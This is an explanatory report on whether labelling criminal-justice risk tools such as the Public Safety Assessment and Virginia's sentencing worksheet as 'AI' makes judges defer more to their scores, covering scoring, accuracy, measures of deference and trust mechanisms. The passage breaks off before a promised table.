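# Automation bias in criminal-justice risk assessment: does treating a tool as intelligent make judges defer more to it?

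## What is a risk score, and when does a judge defer to it too much?

Judges in US criminal courts often receive a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court, be arrested again or reoffend. Most scores come from actuarial instruments, which apply a fixed formula to recorded facts such as age and prior convictions. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which about two thirds of counties reported using such an instrument before trial. The score is advisory, so a judge may accept, adjust or ignore it.

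Psychologists use the term automation bias for following a machine's output even though it is wrong, or overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it. People who worry about this in court usually combine three claims that need separate evidence: that scores influence judges, that judges follow scores when they should not, and that judges defer more when a tool is presented as intelligent, for example when a formula is called "AI" rather than a statistical model. If bail decisions shift because a county adopts a tool, that supports the first claim, but it doesn't show whether the shift was a mistake or whether the tool's name contributed to it.

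### The hearing

A person booked into a US jail usually sees a judge within 24 to 36 hours, according to *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a study of a risk instrument in Multnomah County, Oregon. At this first appearance, or bail hearing, the judge (in some places a magistrate or hearing officer) decides whether to release the defendant while the case continues, and on what conditions. The judge does not decide guilt. The mildest condition is a signed promise to return. Stricter ones include regular check-ins, drug tests, an order to stay away from someone, and cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit before leaving jail.

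Defendants who cannot afford bail stay in jail, and that affects the rest of the case. *Requiring Written Bail Determinations* (Smith, 2026) cites a 2017 study of misdemeanor cases by Paul Heaton, Sandra Mayson and Megan Stevenson, who concluded that pretrial detention makes a guilty plea 25% more likely for reasons unrelated to guilt.

When deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, a judge mainly considers whether the defendant will return to court and whether he will commit a new crime in the meantime. State laws differ on how to weigh these two risks. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) cites Arizona and Iowa, where judges consider both risks along with other factors, and New York, whose statute concerned only the risk of missing court.

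Judges make these forecasts quickly. In Harris County, Texas, a federal court found in 2017 that hearing officers dealt with up to 45 people in a row by video, at one to two minutes each. Smith recounts that defendants almost never had a lawyer and that the officers mostly applied a bail schedule, a preset list of amounts by offense. In 2015 they went below the listed amount in 7.2% of cases and above it in 10.7%. Heavy deference is therefore older than risk software, since these officials deferred heavily to a listed amount that involved no prediction about the individual.

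Hearings in Illinois were only slightly longer. Stemen and Griffin (2024), in *Some Observations*, found that nearly all hearings in four counties in June 2022 took four to six minutes. After the state abolished cash bail in September 2023, median times were between four and seven minutes overall, and between 10 and 30 minutes when prosecutors asked for detention. Before the change, judges in these counties gave no reason for between 49% and 88% of their bond decisions. When Cook County judges did mention something specific to the case, it was most often the risk score or the defendant's parole or probation status. This may reflect deference to the score, but a judge can also cite a score that merely confirms a decision already made.

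Imai and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and describe the information the judge received. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defense lawyer sometimes added how long the defendant had lived in the area, where he worked and whether he had family nearby. The prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or the criminal record. In about half of the cases, selected by the last digit of the case number, the judge also received a printout with the risk scores, a recommendation, and the age and criminal history used to produce them. Court staff calculated the scores from online records.

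### From nine facts to a recommendation

The printout in Dane County came from the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which many US courts use before trial. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, developed it. According to the foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), researchers used 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions to pick the nine factors that best predicted trouble after release. Eight factors concern the current charge and the defendant's record, and the ninth is age. The PSA does not use race or gender, and it does not require an interview with the defendant.

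The formula yields three results: a 1-to-6 score for the risk of missing court, a 1-to-6 score for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. Lower scores mean lower risk. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the project that helps courts use the instrument, published the complete scoring rules in its guide *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

Police arrest Paul Keller, an invented 30-year-old defendant, for shoplifting. He has a pending drug possession charge and one old misdemeanor conviction for trespass. He missed a court date last year and has never served a prison or jail sentence. The table shows his points; a dash means the factor does not count in that column.

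| Factor | Keller | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 30 | – | 0 | – |
| Current offense violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge pending at arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
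| Missed court in past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4** | **5** | **2** |
| **Result** | | **4 of 6** | **4 of 6** | **No flag** |

The row for a conviction of either kind combines the two rows above it, so there are still nine factors. A table converts points into scores. Three or four points for missing court give a score of 4, as do five or six points for a new arrest. The violence flag appears at four points. If Keller had been 22, he would have had two more points for a new arrest, for a total of seven and a score of 5.

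Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits courts from scoring by hand, to avoid human error, and requires staff to show all nine answers and all three results in the report. A judge who has time can therefore check the answers behind the scores.

A score is separate from a recommendation, which is the action attached to the score. Each county writes its own grid for turning scores into recommendations. In the grid of Tuolumne County (2024), in California, a defendant with two scores of 4 gets release level 2, one step above the bottom. In the City of New Orleans' *Decision-Making Matrix*, the same scores give risk level 4, one step below the top. The levels are not directly comparable, since each place attaches its own conditions to them. But in both places, the recommendation combines a forecast with local policy on how much risk to tolerate and what to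 do about it. A judge who departs from a recommendation (an override) may therefore still agree with the forecast.

Counties also use the recommendation differently. In Dane County, it was either cash bail or a signed promise. Lovins and Magnuson report that judges in Multnomah County use the scores only to decide how closely to monitor people they have already chosen to release. That county also leaves the violence flag out of the judge's report, because places that use the PSA have found that the flag labels too many people dangerous. In New Orleans, the flag raises a defendant by one level.

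COMPAS, a commercial instrument that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for risk of reoffending, is harder to analyze. According to the R Street Institute (2023), a think tank, it draws on criminal history, substance use, family, employment and education, and living situation, but the company does not disclose the specifics. In a review of research on risk tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026, *Man and Machine*) note that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS point to something close to a weighted sum. If so, it resembles the PSA more than its reputation suggests, whether or not either should be called artificial intelligence. But nobody in the courtroom could redo Keller's table for COMPAS.

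### How good the scores are

A risk score describes a group. The Tuolumne grid prints a success rate beside each score, and for a new-arrest score of 4, which is Keller's, the rate is 68%. Of 100 released people with that score, about 68 would avoid another arrest and 32 would not, and a judge cannot tell from the score which outcome Keller will have. Even at the worst score, 6, the printed rate is 47%.

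Researchers usually summarize a tool's accuracy with the AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Coin tossing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is popular because the percentage of correct predictions can mislead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a model that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time but useless.

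The same authors report AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for pretrial tools, citing a review by Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues of 11 studies of six instruments. A tool in that range puts the pair in the wrong order between 27 and 36 times in 100. More recently, *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) found slightly lower values for the PSA, from 0.58 to 0.69, across 22,387 felony cases in New Mexico.

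The AUC measures how well a tool ranks defendants by risk, and *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* explains that it doesn't measure how often people at each risk level reoffend. For example, a two-level tool that rates three quarters of eventual reoffenders "high" and three quarters of everyone else "low" has an AUC of 0.75 wherever those proportions hold. In a court where 25% of defendants reoffend, half of the "high" group will reoffend, but in a court where 5% do, only about 14% of that group will. A judge who takes "high" to mean "will probably reoffend" would be badly wrong in the second court, even though the tool ranks defendants equally well in both.

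People disagree about how good these numbers are. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that once promoted the tools, turned against them in 2020 and called their output "very weak guesses about the future". Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) quote and reject that verdict in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. They compare the tools with an unaided judge who has a few minutes and a stack of documents, and they cite decades of research in which statistical predictions beat human judgment of future behavior.

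### Automation bias and reasonable deference

If that comparison is right, some deference is sensible. Deference here means letting a score or recommendation move one's decision, whether or not that is wise. A judge who was inclined to detain Keller, saw two middling scores and released him with monthly check-ins has deferred, and may well have decided better for it. The case for deferring is weaker than it first looks, though. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that direct comparisons of algorithms with judges give mixed results, partly because judges have information that no formula receives. (They also respond to things that predict little, such as a defendant's demeanor.)

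Automation bias is deference that causes error. The idea comes largely from research on pilots in highly automated cockpits, who tended to rely on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, define it as following a tool without noticing or considering available information that would show its recommendation to be wrong. They distinguish two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. A pilot who misses a real fault because no warning came on makes an omission error.

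A commission error in court could go like this. Suppose a judge had dismissed Keller's drug charge a week before the shoplifting arrest, but the database still listed it as pending. Correcting that answer takes three points off his new-arrest total and lowers the score from 4 to 2. (His score for missing court stays at 4, since three points and four points convert to the same number.) In New Orleans he belongs on level 2, but the printout shows level 4. His lawyer mentions the dismissal, but the judge, with a dozen people waiting, imposes the conditions for level 4 anyway. If nobody in the room had known about the dismissal, the outcome would have been just as wrong for Keller, but it would not have been automation bias, because the judge would have had nothing to check the score against.

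As an example of an omission error, suppose prosecutors charge a 35-year-old who has no record with attempted murder. The PSA gives any violent charge, however grave, two of the four points needed for a violence flag. He scores 1 and 1 with no flag, the same as a first-time shoplifter. Suppose the police affidavit also records his threat to come back for the victim. A judge who glances at the printout and releases him without ordering him to stay away from her has missed the threat, which the score leaves out. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research promotes the PSA, and its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* notes that such a defendant scores very low and that many jurisdictions therefore add separate guidance for serious violent charges.

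Automation bias is harder to identify in court than in a cockpit. A pilot could in principle find out whether an engine is on fire, but predictions about what people will do have an uncertainty that no amount of checking removes, as De-Arteaga and colleagues observe. If police arrest Keller again next month, that does not make his score of 4 wrong, because about a third of people with that score get arrested again. For this purpose, a score is wrong when it rests on false inputs or a faulty calculation, or when other facts in the case should clearly have changed the estimate. One bad outcome after release is therefore poor evidence that the judge deferred too much.

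The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people discount good advice from a machine, often after seeing it make a mistake. A judge who ignores every score will never show automation bias, but may still make worse decisions than a judge who sometimes defers too much.

### Measuring deference

Laboratory studies often use a figure called the weight of advice. The participant makes an estimate, sees the advice, and estimates again. The weight is the share of the distance toward the advice that the person then moves:

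weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first puts a defendant's chance of rearrest at 40%, sees a score that corresponds to 60%, and settles on 45%. The participant has moved 5 of the 20 percentage points toward the score, so the weight is 0.25. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the score and 1 for someone who adopts it.

Whether 0.25 is too much or too little depends on how good the advice is. If the person and the tool make errors of the same typical size, and those errors are unrelated and don't tend to be high or low, it is best to average the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. If the person's errors instead have three times the variance of the tool's, the best weight is 0.75. A high weight therefore doesn't prove automation bias. Not every shift toward the tool's number reflects trust, either,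 since a number can pull a person's estimate toward it just because the person saw it first (anchoring).

Judges in real hearings do not write down a first estimate, so field studies count decisions, which makes it easy to mistake agreement for influence. Suppose a judge's decisions match the recommendation in 70 of 100 cases when the court shows it to her, and in 65 of 100 similar cases when the court hides it. Most of the matches would have happened anyway, because she and the formula use much of the same record and often reach the same answer independently. Showing her the recommendation added about five matches on net, though it may have drawn her toward the recommendation in eight cases and pushed her away in three.

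In Dane County, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it, according to the tables in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The printout's influence is the difference, 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Reporting that the judge "followed the algorithm" in three cases out of four would therefore overstate its influence by a factor of more than ten, even though the rate of agreement is correct. The difference also doesn't show whether the additional matches were good decisions.

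Researchers can measure over-reliance by how often people follow wrong advice. If an experimenter plants 20 wrong scores and participants follow 12 of them, the rate is 60%. Researchers also need a comparison group. If people who never saw the scores would have made the same mistake in 8 of the 20 cases, the advice accounts for a net increase of about four errors. An experimenter can measure this because she knows which scores are wrong. In a real court, as Ben-Michael and colleagues explain, once a judge has set cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if she had released him on a promise.

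## Are these tools artificial intelligence, and do judges see them that way?

The idea that judges defer more to a tool because it seems intelligent assumes that they see it as intelligent. Most risk tools are formulas simple enough to work out on paper, and there is little evidence that judges think of them as AI.

### Inside the tools

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, describe almost every current risk tool as a "weighted checklist" that adds up points, as in Keller's table. Statisticians usually derive the points from past cases by regression, a method that estimates how strongly each fact is linked to later arrests when the other facts stay the same. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the PSA's designers appear to have used logistic regression, the standard version for yes-or-no outcomes, and then rounded the results to whole numbers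 to make scoring easier. They add that the PSA and COMPAS resemble the LSI-R, a 1990s tool widely used in sentencing and probation. Its developers offered it as a systematic alternative to a clinician's judgment.

In machine learning, a computer tries many versions of a formula on past cases and keeps the one that makes the smallest errors. People still choose the data and the method, but they don't decide in advance how to combine the facts. In one such method, the random forest, the computer builds hundreds of decision trees, each from a random sample of past cases. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25, and each answer determines the next question. Every tree makes a prediction, and the forest combines the predictions.

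In the PSA, a pending charge adds the same number of points whether the defendant is 22 or 60. In a random forest, a pending charge could matter a great deal for a 22-year-old and hardly at all for a 60-year-old, if past cases showed that pattern. But nobody can check a random forest's result by hand. The two methods are not entirely distinct, though, since in both a computer fits numbers to old records.

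Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real-world use of advanced machine learning in crime risk assessment, a random forest for Pennsylvania's parole board. Board members began receiving its forecasts in 2013, according to *Judging Risk*, a study of how officials use risk tools. The board decides whether to release people from prison, so even this case did not involve a judge.

Courts may lose little accuracy by using a simple checklist instead of machine learning. In an *Online Appendix* to their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) compared Virginia's sentencing checklist with a random forest of 1,000 trees, which used every fact on the checklist and many others, including exact age and race. The random forest had an AUC of 0.591, against 0.579 for the checklist, and the margins of error overlapped. Both figures are low, probably because Virginia scores only people convicted of similar,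 low-level offenses, who are hard to rank. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that machine learning adds little here because it helps most with rich data such as images, sound or text, while risk tools use only a short list of facts.

### A worksheet in Virginia

Virginia's checklist has had several names, and some of them describe it poorly. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds, legislators asked a new sentencing commission to look for the 25% of prison-bound drug and property offenders who posed the least risk, so that judges could consider probation or another alternative to prison. The commission began testing the checklist in 1997 and introduced it statewide in 2002.

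The instrument is a worksheet that a probation officer or prosecutor fills in after conviction. The pilot version, described in *Risk Assessment A New Approach to Sentencing Non Violent Offenders* (Kleiman, Ostrom and Kauder, 2004), had eleven items. Being male added one point, as did being unemployed. Offenders who scored 9 or less were recommended for an alternative punishment. A man with 8 points from the other nine items would score 9 and get the recommendation if he had a job, but would score 10 and not get it if he was unemployed.

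A judge can ignore this arithmetic. Stevenson and Doleac describe a cover sheet that shows the sentence range from the state's guidelines and, below it, a checkbox labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The judge has to flip through the worksheets to see the score. People also make mistakes on such forms. Kleiman and colleagues excluded 478 of 5,158 pilot cases because the worksheets had missing information, errors or question marks.

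The worksheet does not learn from experience. When Kleiman and colleagues followed 555 offenders who had received alternative punishments, unemployment did not help predict new convictions. The statewide version of 2002 still counted employment, and the item disappeared only after a revision in 2013. (A random forest doesn't learn on the job either, unless someone retrains it.)

### From "actuarial" to "AI"

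Virginia's own term for the tool has hardly changed. The Virginia Code (2014) uses the phrase "offender risk assessment instrument". In its 2025 annual report, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission still calls it an "empirically-based risk assessment instrument", which now has one version for drug offenses and another for larceny and fraud. The commission received the form in 4,225 cases that fiscal year.

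Other people's names for such tools have changed more. In 2004 Kleiman and colleagues called Virginia's instrument "actuarial", a word from insurance for predictions based on group statistics. "Evidence-based" became popular in the following years. Kentucky's legislature used it in a 2011 law that required risk assessment before trial, and a Virginia judge who answered a survey in 2017 or 2018 grouped the state's worksheet with "Evidence Based Practices". By then "algorithm" was also spreading. Court Leader's *The Risks and Rewards of Risk Assessments* (2017), a paper on court management, listed Virginia among the states with sentencing algorithms. The American Judges Association's *Are There Lessons to Be Learned in Kentucky and Virginia?* (2018) urged judges to take great care with "algorithmic risk assessment tools". "AI" is the latest addition. This order is only approximate because people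 kept using the older words. The American Law Institute, for example, still recommended "actuarial instruments" in its 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code.

The economists Stevenson and Doleac used the word "algorithmic" in the title of their 2019 paper on the Virginia worksheet, and kept it in the final version, published in an economics journal (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024). The word fits a worksheet because an algorithm is any fixed set of steps for reaching an answer, and they explained to readers that the tool was a checklist.

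Tulane University's press release *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes another study, which covered more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. It says judges "used AI software to score each offender's risk", but a probation officer or prosecutor filled in the form. The press release doesn't explain that the "AI" was a worksheet listing items with points beside them. The study's lead author, Yi-Jen Ho, recommended "better AI system training", which for a worksheet would mean that statisticians recalculate the points.

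### The dispute over the label

Some scholars and commentators apply "AI" to risk tools in general. Fine, Le and Miller (2023), in *Content Analysis of Judges' Sentiments Toward Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment Tools*, describe risk assessment in bail and sentencing as the most common use of AI in the justice system. A federal judge moderated a panel at the University of Virginia's law school that discussed "artificial intelligence risk assessment tools in sentencing", according to UVA Law's *Artificial-Intelligence-panel*. Bacon's article on Stevenson and Doleac's findings, *Virginia Judges, 1; Artificial Intelligence, 0*, uses "algorithm" in its opening paragraph but "Artificial Intelligence" in its headline.

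The AI label is also useful to people who want courts to be more careful. In *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Tools*, a guide for judges from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Lacambra (2018) warned that agencies were buying such systems without enough vetting, testing or understanding. The technique hardly matters for urging caution, since an untested checklist can harm a defendant just as an untested neural network can. The AI Incident Database likewise lists Virginia's worksheet as an AI incident, in its entry *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), because the worksheet failed to lower incarceration rates.

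By contrast, the mathematics magazine Plus objects to calling England's Offender Assessment System intelligent. Judges in England and Wales have received its scores in pre-sentence reports since the late 1990s. Plus argues that the scoring part is an old-fashioned list of instructions that a person could also follow. By that test, neither the PSA nor the Virginia worksheet is AI. But the test is debatable, because programs built from explicit rules, known as expert systems, counted as AI long before machine learning became the dominant approach.

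Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make a more practical objection: "AI" and "algorithm" are broad enough to obscure how the tools work. Fine and colleagues, for example, write that AI models learn and become more accurate over time through machine learning. That does not describe the fixed formulas that most judges receive, and a judge who believed it would have a mistaken reason to trust them.

### What judges think they are looking at

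The most direct evidence on whether professionals recognize these tools as AI is thin. It comes from interviews that Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) describe in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, held before their experiments with 1,019 people who had worked in law or law enforcement. The interviews suggested that most legal professionals did not recognize tools they often used as algorithms or AI, so the researchers did not screen participants for experience with algorithms. They mention this only to explain how they chose their sample, and did not set out to measure it. The finding also concerns legal professionals in general, who use software for tasks such as searching documents and reviewing contracts, so it may not apply to risk assessment tools. Still, it fits the impression of Brian MacKenzie, a retired judge, who wrote in *AI in the Courts* (2025)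 that courts already use AI for tasks such as risk assessment "whether judges and lawyers know it or not".

*Judging Risk* surveyed Virginia's circuit court judges, who handle felonies, and 85 of the 161 replied. Eight in ten said they were familiar or very familiar with the state's risk assessment worksheet. In written comments, judges called it a tool or an assessment. One who paid "very little attention" to the worksheets added, "I also don't go to psychics." The survey asked specifically about the instrument, so the judges had little reason to mention AI. But people who have handled a form for years seem unlikely to think there is an intelligent machine behind it.

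The National Judicial College, which trains judges in Reno, Nevada, used its January 2020 question of the month to ask judges whether they saw promise in artificial intelligence as a way to take bias out of bail and sentencing decisions. It explained artificial intelligence as "using computer programs and algorithms". Fine and colleagues analyzed the replies and found that 243 of 381 judges (64%) answered no.

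Of the judges, 168 left comments. The researchers split these into 325 statements, each with a single idea, and rated 229 as negative, 33 as neutral and 63 as positive. They also sorted the statements by theme, and one statement could fall under several. The most common theme, with 84 statements, was that these decisions involve things only humans can understand. Judges raised concerns about the data or the programming in 73 statements and defended judicial discretion in 61. They mentioned some practical benefit in 48 and suggested in 18 that AI might reduce bias.

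A judge who answered "no" to the College's question may still find a risk score useful but doubt that it removes bias, particularly if the arrest records it is based on reflect biased policing. The College surveyed only judges on its own mailing list, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. It did not ask respondents how familiar they were with AI.

The comments suggest that the judges had different things in mind. One compared AI unfavorably with human interaction, "which is more telling than any paper test", and may have been thinking of a checklist. Another objected to a process that is "hidden and always changing", which describes neither the PSA nor Virginia's worksheet. A third foresaw a "dystopian nightmare" in which AI replaces judges. The 64% figure therefore combines opinions about existing risk tools with opinions about machines that no US court uses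 to decide bail.

Kennedy and colleagues describe what is apparently the same survey very differently. Citing a 2020 article, they write that 65% of 369 judges considered AI a useful tool for dealing with bias, provided that it never completely replaced a judge's discretion. The lower total could be an earlier count, but 12 more replies could not have changed the result from 65% in favor to 64% against. Perhaps 65% was the share who had answered no by then, and the more favorable description came from the written comments. Fine and colleagues worked with the individual responses, so their figures are safer to use.

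A label can affect a judge's decision only if the judge has encountered it and connects it with the tool. The checkbox on Virginia's cover sheet mentions neither AI nor algorithms. Stevenson and Doleac found that sentences in Virginia moved with the scores, but they studied the early 2000s, when the people evaluating the worksheet for the courts called it actuarial. The word "AI" is therefore very unlikely to explain the scores' influence.

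Judges now have more chances to come across the label "AI." UNC School of Government's *Artificial Intelligence and the Courts* describes a conference for people who train judges, where a panel discussed AI in preventing, investigating and punishing crime. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges* advises judges to ask how AI is informing judicial decisions. A judge who learns in a course that risk scores are AI could start to see familiar scores differently. The term may also suggest something more capable now than it did in January 2020, almost three years before the release of ChatGPT. It is unknown how many judges now associate it with their own county's risk scores.

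## Why would seeing a tool as intelligent change how far a judge trusts it?

For the word "AI" to make a bail decision worse, four things have to happen:

1. The label changes what the judge believes about the tool's ability.
2. That belief changes how much weight she gives the score.
3. The change in weight changes her decision.
4. The new decision is worse than the one she would otherwise have made.

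Any step in this chain can fail. A judge who knows the PSA as a nine-item form will probably not think more of it because a training course called it AI. Another may find the label impressive but believe that her job is to judge Paul Keller, whatever happened to other people with his record, and so give his scores no more weight than before. A third might raise her estimate of Keller's risk because of the label but still release him, because even the higher estimate is too low for her to jail him. And if a judge was about to jail him on a hunch, and the label led her to trust his middling scores instead, it may have improved her decision.

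Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, traced poor use of automation to three causes: people don't notice that they can choose between the machine and their own effort, they misjudge how useful each option is, or they knowingly pick the worse one. A tool's label could cause or correct a misjudgment of its usefulness, but it would do little to change the choice of someone who knowingly picks the worse option.

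*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior that also depends on workload, time and self-confidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that a person can trust a tool's estimate and still set it aside because something else matters more in that case. A survey in which judges said they trusted "AI" more than "statistics" would therefore be good evidence about their beliefs but weak evidence about their bail decisions.

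### Reasons to defer more

The best-known explanation for extra trust is the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people assume that a machine is objective and precise because it is a machine. S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State, described it in *The MAIN Model* (2008). He drew on an experiment in which he and Clifford Nass gave people identical online news stories and varied who had supposedly selected them. Participants rated the stories higher when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they thought news editors had. Sundar argued that this was because people assume a computer has no ideology. But participants rated the stories highest when they thought other users had chosen them. Other users are unlikely to be seen as objective, so the experiment doesn't show that people wanted objectivity.

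The same idea appears in writing about courts. In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Busuioc (2020) warns that algorithms in areas such as policing and bail can repackage old biases with a "veneer of neutrality and mathematical objectivity". Her argument concerns how the tools look to people, and she did not measure whether that appearance misleads officials.

According to Liao and Sundar, people can evaluate information carefully or respond to cues, which are surface features that suggest quality. They tend to take the second route, a shortcut, when they lack the time, knowledge or motivation for careful evaluation. The word "AI" on a form could serve as a cue, but so could other things on the same page. Liao and Sundar mention an authority heuristic, which a regulator's certificate can trigger, and a numeric heuristic, by which people associate numerical explanations with algorithmic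 intelligence. A 1-to-6 score on court stationery might therefore impress a judge even if the form doesn't mention AI.

Researchers disagree about how reliably these cues work. *A multilevel framework for AI governance* (2023) describes the machine heuristic as a robust effect that simple cues can elicit. But *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic* (2025) lists mixed results from experiments on automated journalism. In some, readers preferred machine authors, in some they preferred human authors, and in others there was hardly any difference.

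The variation may arise partly because people hold different beliefs about machines. Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* describes a test in which 160 people used a chat agent, either human or machine, to buy a plane ticket. The agent then asked for their credit card details. People who strongly believed machines were superior were more willing to give the details to the machine, but the type of agent made no difference to people without that belief. The researchers recorded what participants said they would do, and nobody's card was at risk. If judges are similar, the label would influence only those who already think highly of machines.

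All these experiments compare a machine with a person, so they test a source effect. A judge reading a risk score is using a formula whatever it is called, so a label effect would occur only if "AI" triggered the shortcut more strongly than "checklist" does. It might not, since "intelligent" could suggest something closer to a person than a worksheet that mechanically adds up points, and Sundar expected a humanlike appearance to weaken the impression of objectivity.

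Algorithm appreciation is also defined in more than one way. It usually means giving a machine's advice more weight than the same advice from a person, but *A multilevel framework for AI governance*, citing work by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, describes it as the belief that algorithms are smarter and more objective than humans. Someone can give a machine's advice more weight without believing this, for instance because a number is easier to use than a colleague's long explanation.

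A second reason to defer is that people at first expect automation to be nearly flawless. Psychologists, notably Mary Dzindolet, call this the perfect automation schema, in which people are also unforgiving when the machine fails. A judge with this expectation would see little point in checking whether Keller's pending drug charge was still pending. However, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note that earlier research supported the schema and more recent research has contradicted it.

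Deference also saves effort. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance on decision aids. A judge as rushed as the hearing officers in Harris County only has to think the score is good enough to use. Calling the tool AI might make her more comfortable skipping the checks, but if she is too busy to check the inputs, she may not notice the name either. Some judges may follow a score mainly because it protects them from blame, even if they don't think highly of the tool.

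### Anchoring

Anchoring, the tendency for estimates to shift toward a number seen beforehand, could move a judge's estimate toward the tool's score even if she had no opinion of the tool. Psychologists have produced the effect with numbers that were obviously random. In a hearing, the judge may see the score before she has formed a view of the defendant.

The usual measure of deference doesn't distinguish trust from anchoring. If a judge goes from 30% to 45% after seeing a score of 60%, the weight of advice is 0.5 whether she trusted the tool or was only anchored by the number. Experimenters can learn more by giving several groups the same number under different names. If judges move equally far whether the number is labelled "AI", "statistical checklist" or nothing at all, the name isn't causing the movement, and anchoring becomes a plausible explanation. Experimenters can also have judges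 commit to their own estimate before they see the score. This should weaken anchoring, but a judge who trusts the tool should still move toward its score.

### Reasons to defer less

Other mechanisms, such as algorithm aversion, reduce trust. In *Robophobia*, the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods cites experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who trusted an algorithm lost nearly all faith in it after seeing it err, but did not react that way to human errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite related findings that people rely less on an algorithm that repeats a mistake, and that letting them make small adjustments to its output counters this.

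Judges often see a tool appear to fail. About a third of released people with Keller's new-arrest score are arrested again, just as the score implies, but each arrest can look like the tool's mistake to the judge who released the person. She can't learn in the same way that a high score was wrong if she detained the person. Judges therefore mostly notice cases in which a score seemed too low. A judge who took "intelligent" to mean "rarely wrong" might be disappointed sooner than one who thought of the tool as a rough checklist.

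Some people also distrust machines in decisions that seem moral or personal. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, distinguish a positive machine heuristic, the belief that machines are accurate and precise, from a negative one, the belief that they cannot make nuanced subjective judgments. *Machine heuristic* (2024), which developed a questionnaire from surveys of 1,129 people, sorted the words that describe machines into six groups, including "expert" and "fair" but also "rigid" and "superfluous". The negative heuristic resembles the most common objection in the National Judicial College's survey, that these decisions need human understanding.

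Woods discusses a related worry, uniqueness neglect, which is the fear that a machine will miss what is special about a person. He connects it with a kind of gambling, in which some people know that an algorithm is better on average but choose human judgment because they think it has a better chance of getting a particular case exactly right. That may appeal to a judge who is deciding one defendant's case and has never seen how accurate her own decisions are on average.

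Professional pride is another obstacle to trust. Woods cites research suggesting that experts resist algorithms partly because they are "less open to taking any advice". If so, a judge might discount a colleague's opinion just as heavily. But the label could still matter, because "AI" may sound like a replacement, as it did to one judge in the College's survey, whereas a worksheet from the probation office sounds like help.

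The same label could therefore raise one judge's trust and lower another's. If half the judges in an experiment gave a score more weight because of the label and half gave it less, the average effect could be zero even though the label had affected everyone.

### How much weight is right?

A simple statistical model shows when extra trust is a mistake. Suppose a judge's own risk estimates miss the truth by a typical amount, and the tool's scores do too. Here "typical amount" means the standard deviation, and its square is the variance. Suppose also that the two sets of errors are unrelated and don't lean high or low. If J is the variance of the judge's errors, T is the variance of the tool's, and she puts weight w on the score, her final errors have variance

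(1 − w)² × J + w² × T

This is smallest when

w = J ÷ (J + T)

A judge might estimate a defendant's risk at 30% and then see that the tool's score is 60%. If she believes that she and the tool are both typically off by 20 percentage points, the best weight for the tool's score is 400 ÷ (400 + 400), or 0.5, which gives 45%. If she is then told that the tool is AI and concludes that it is typically off by only 10 points, the weight rises to 400 ÷ (400 + 100), or 0.8, which gives 54%. If her first estimate of the tool's error was right, the extra nine points are bias caused by the label.

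But suppose the tool really is off by only 10 points, and the judge had underrated it. Then her estimate of 45% without the label was nine points too low, and seeing the label leads her to correct it. She sees the same word and makes the same adjustment in both cases. The table shows the typical error of her final estimates for different weights.

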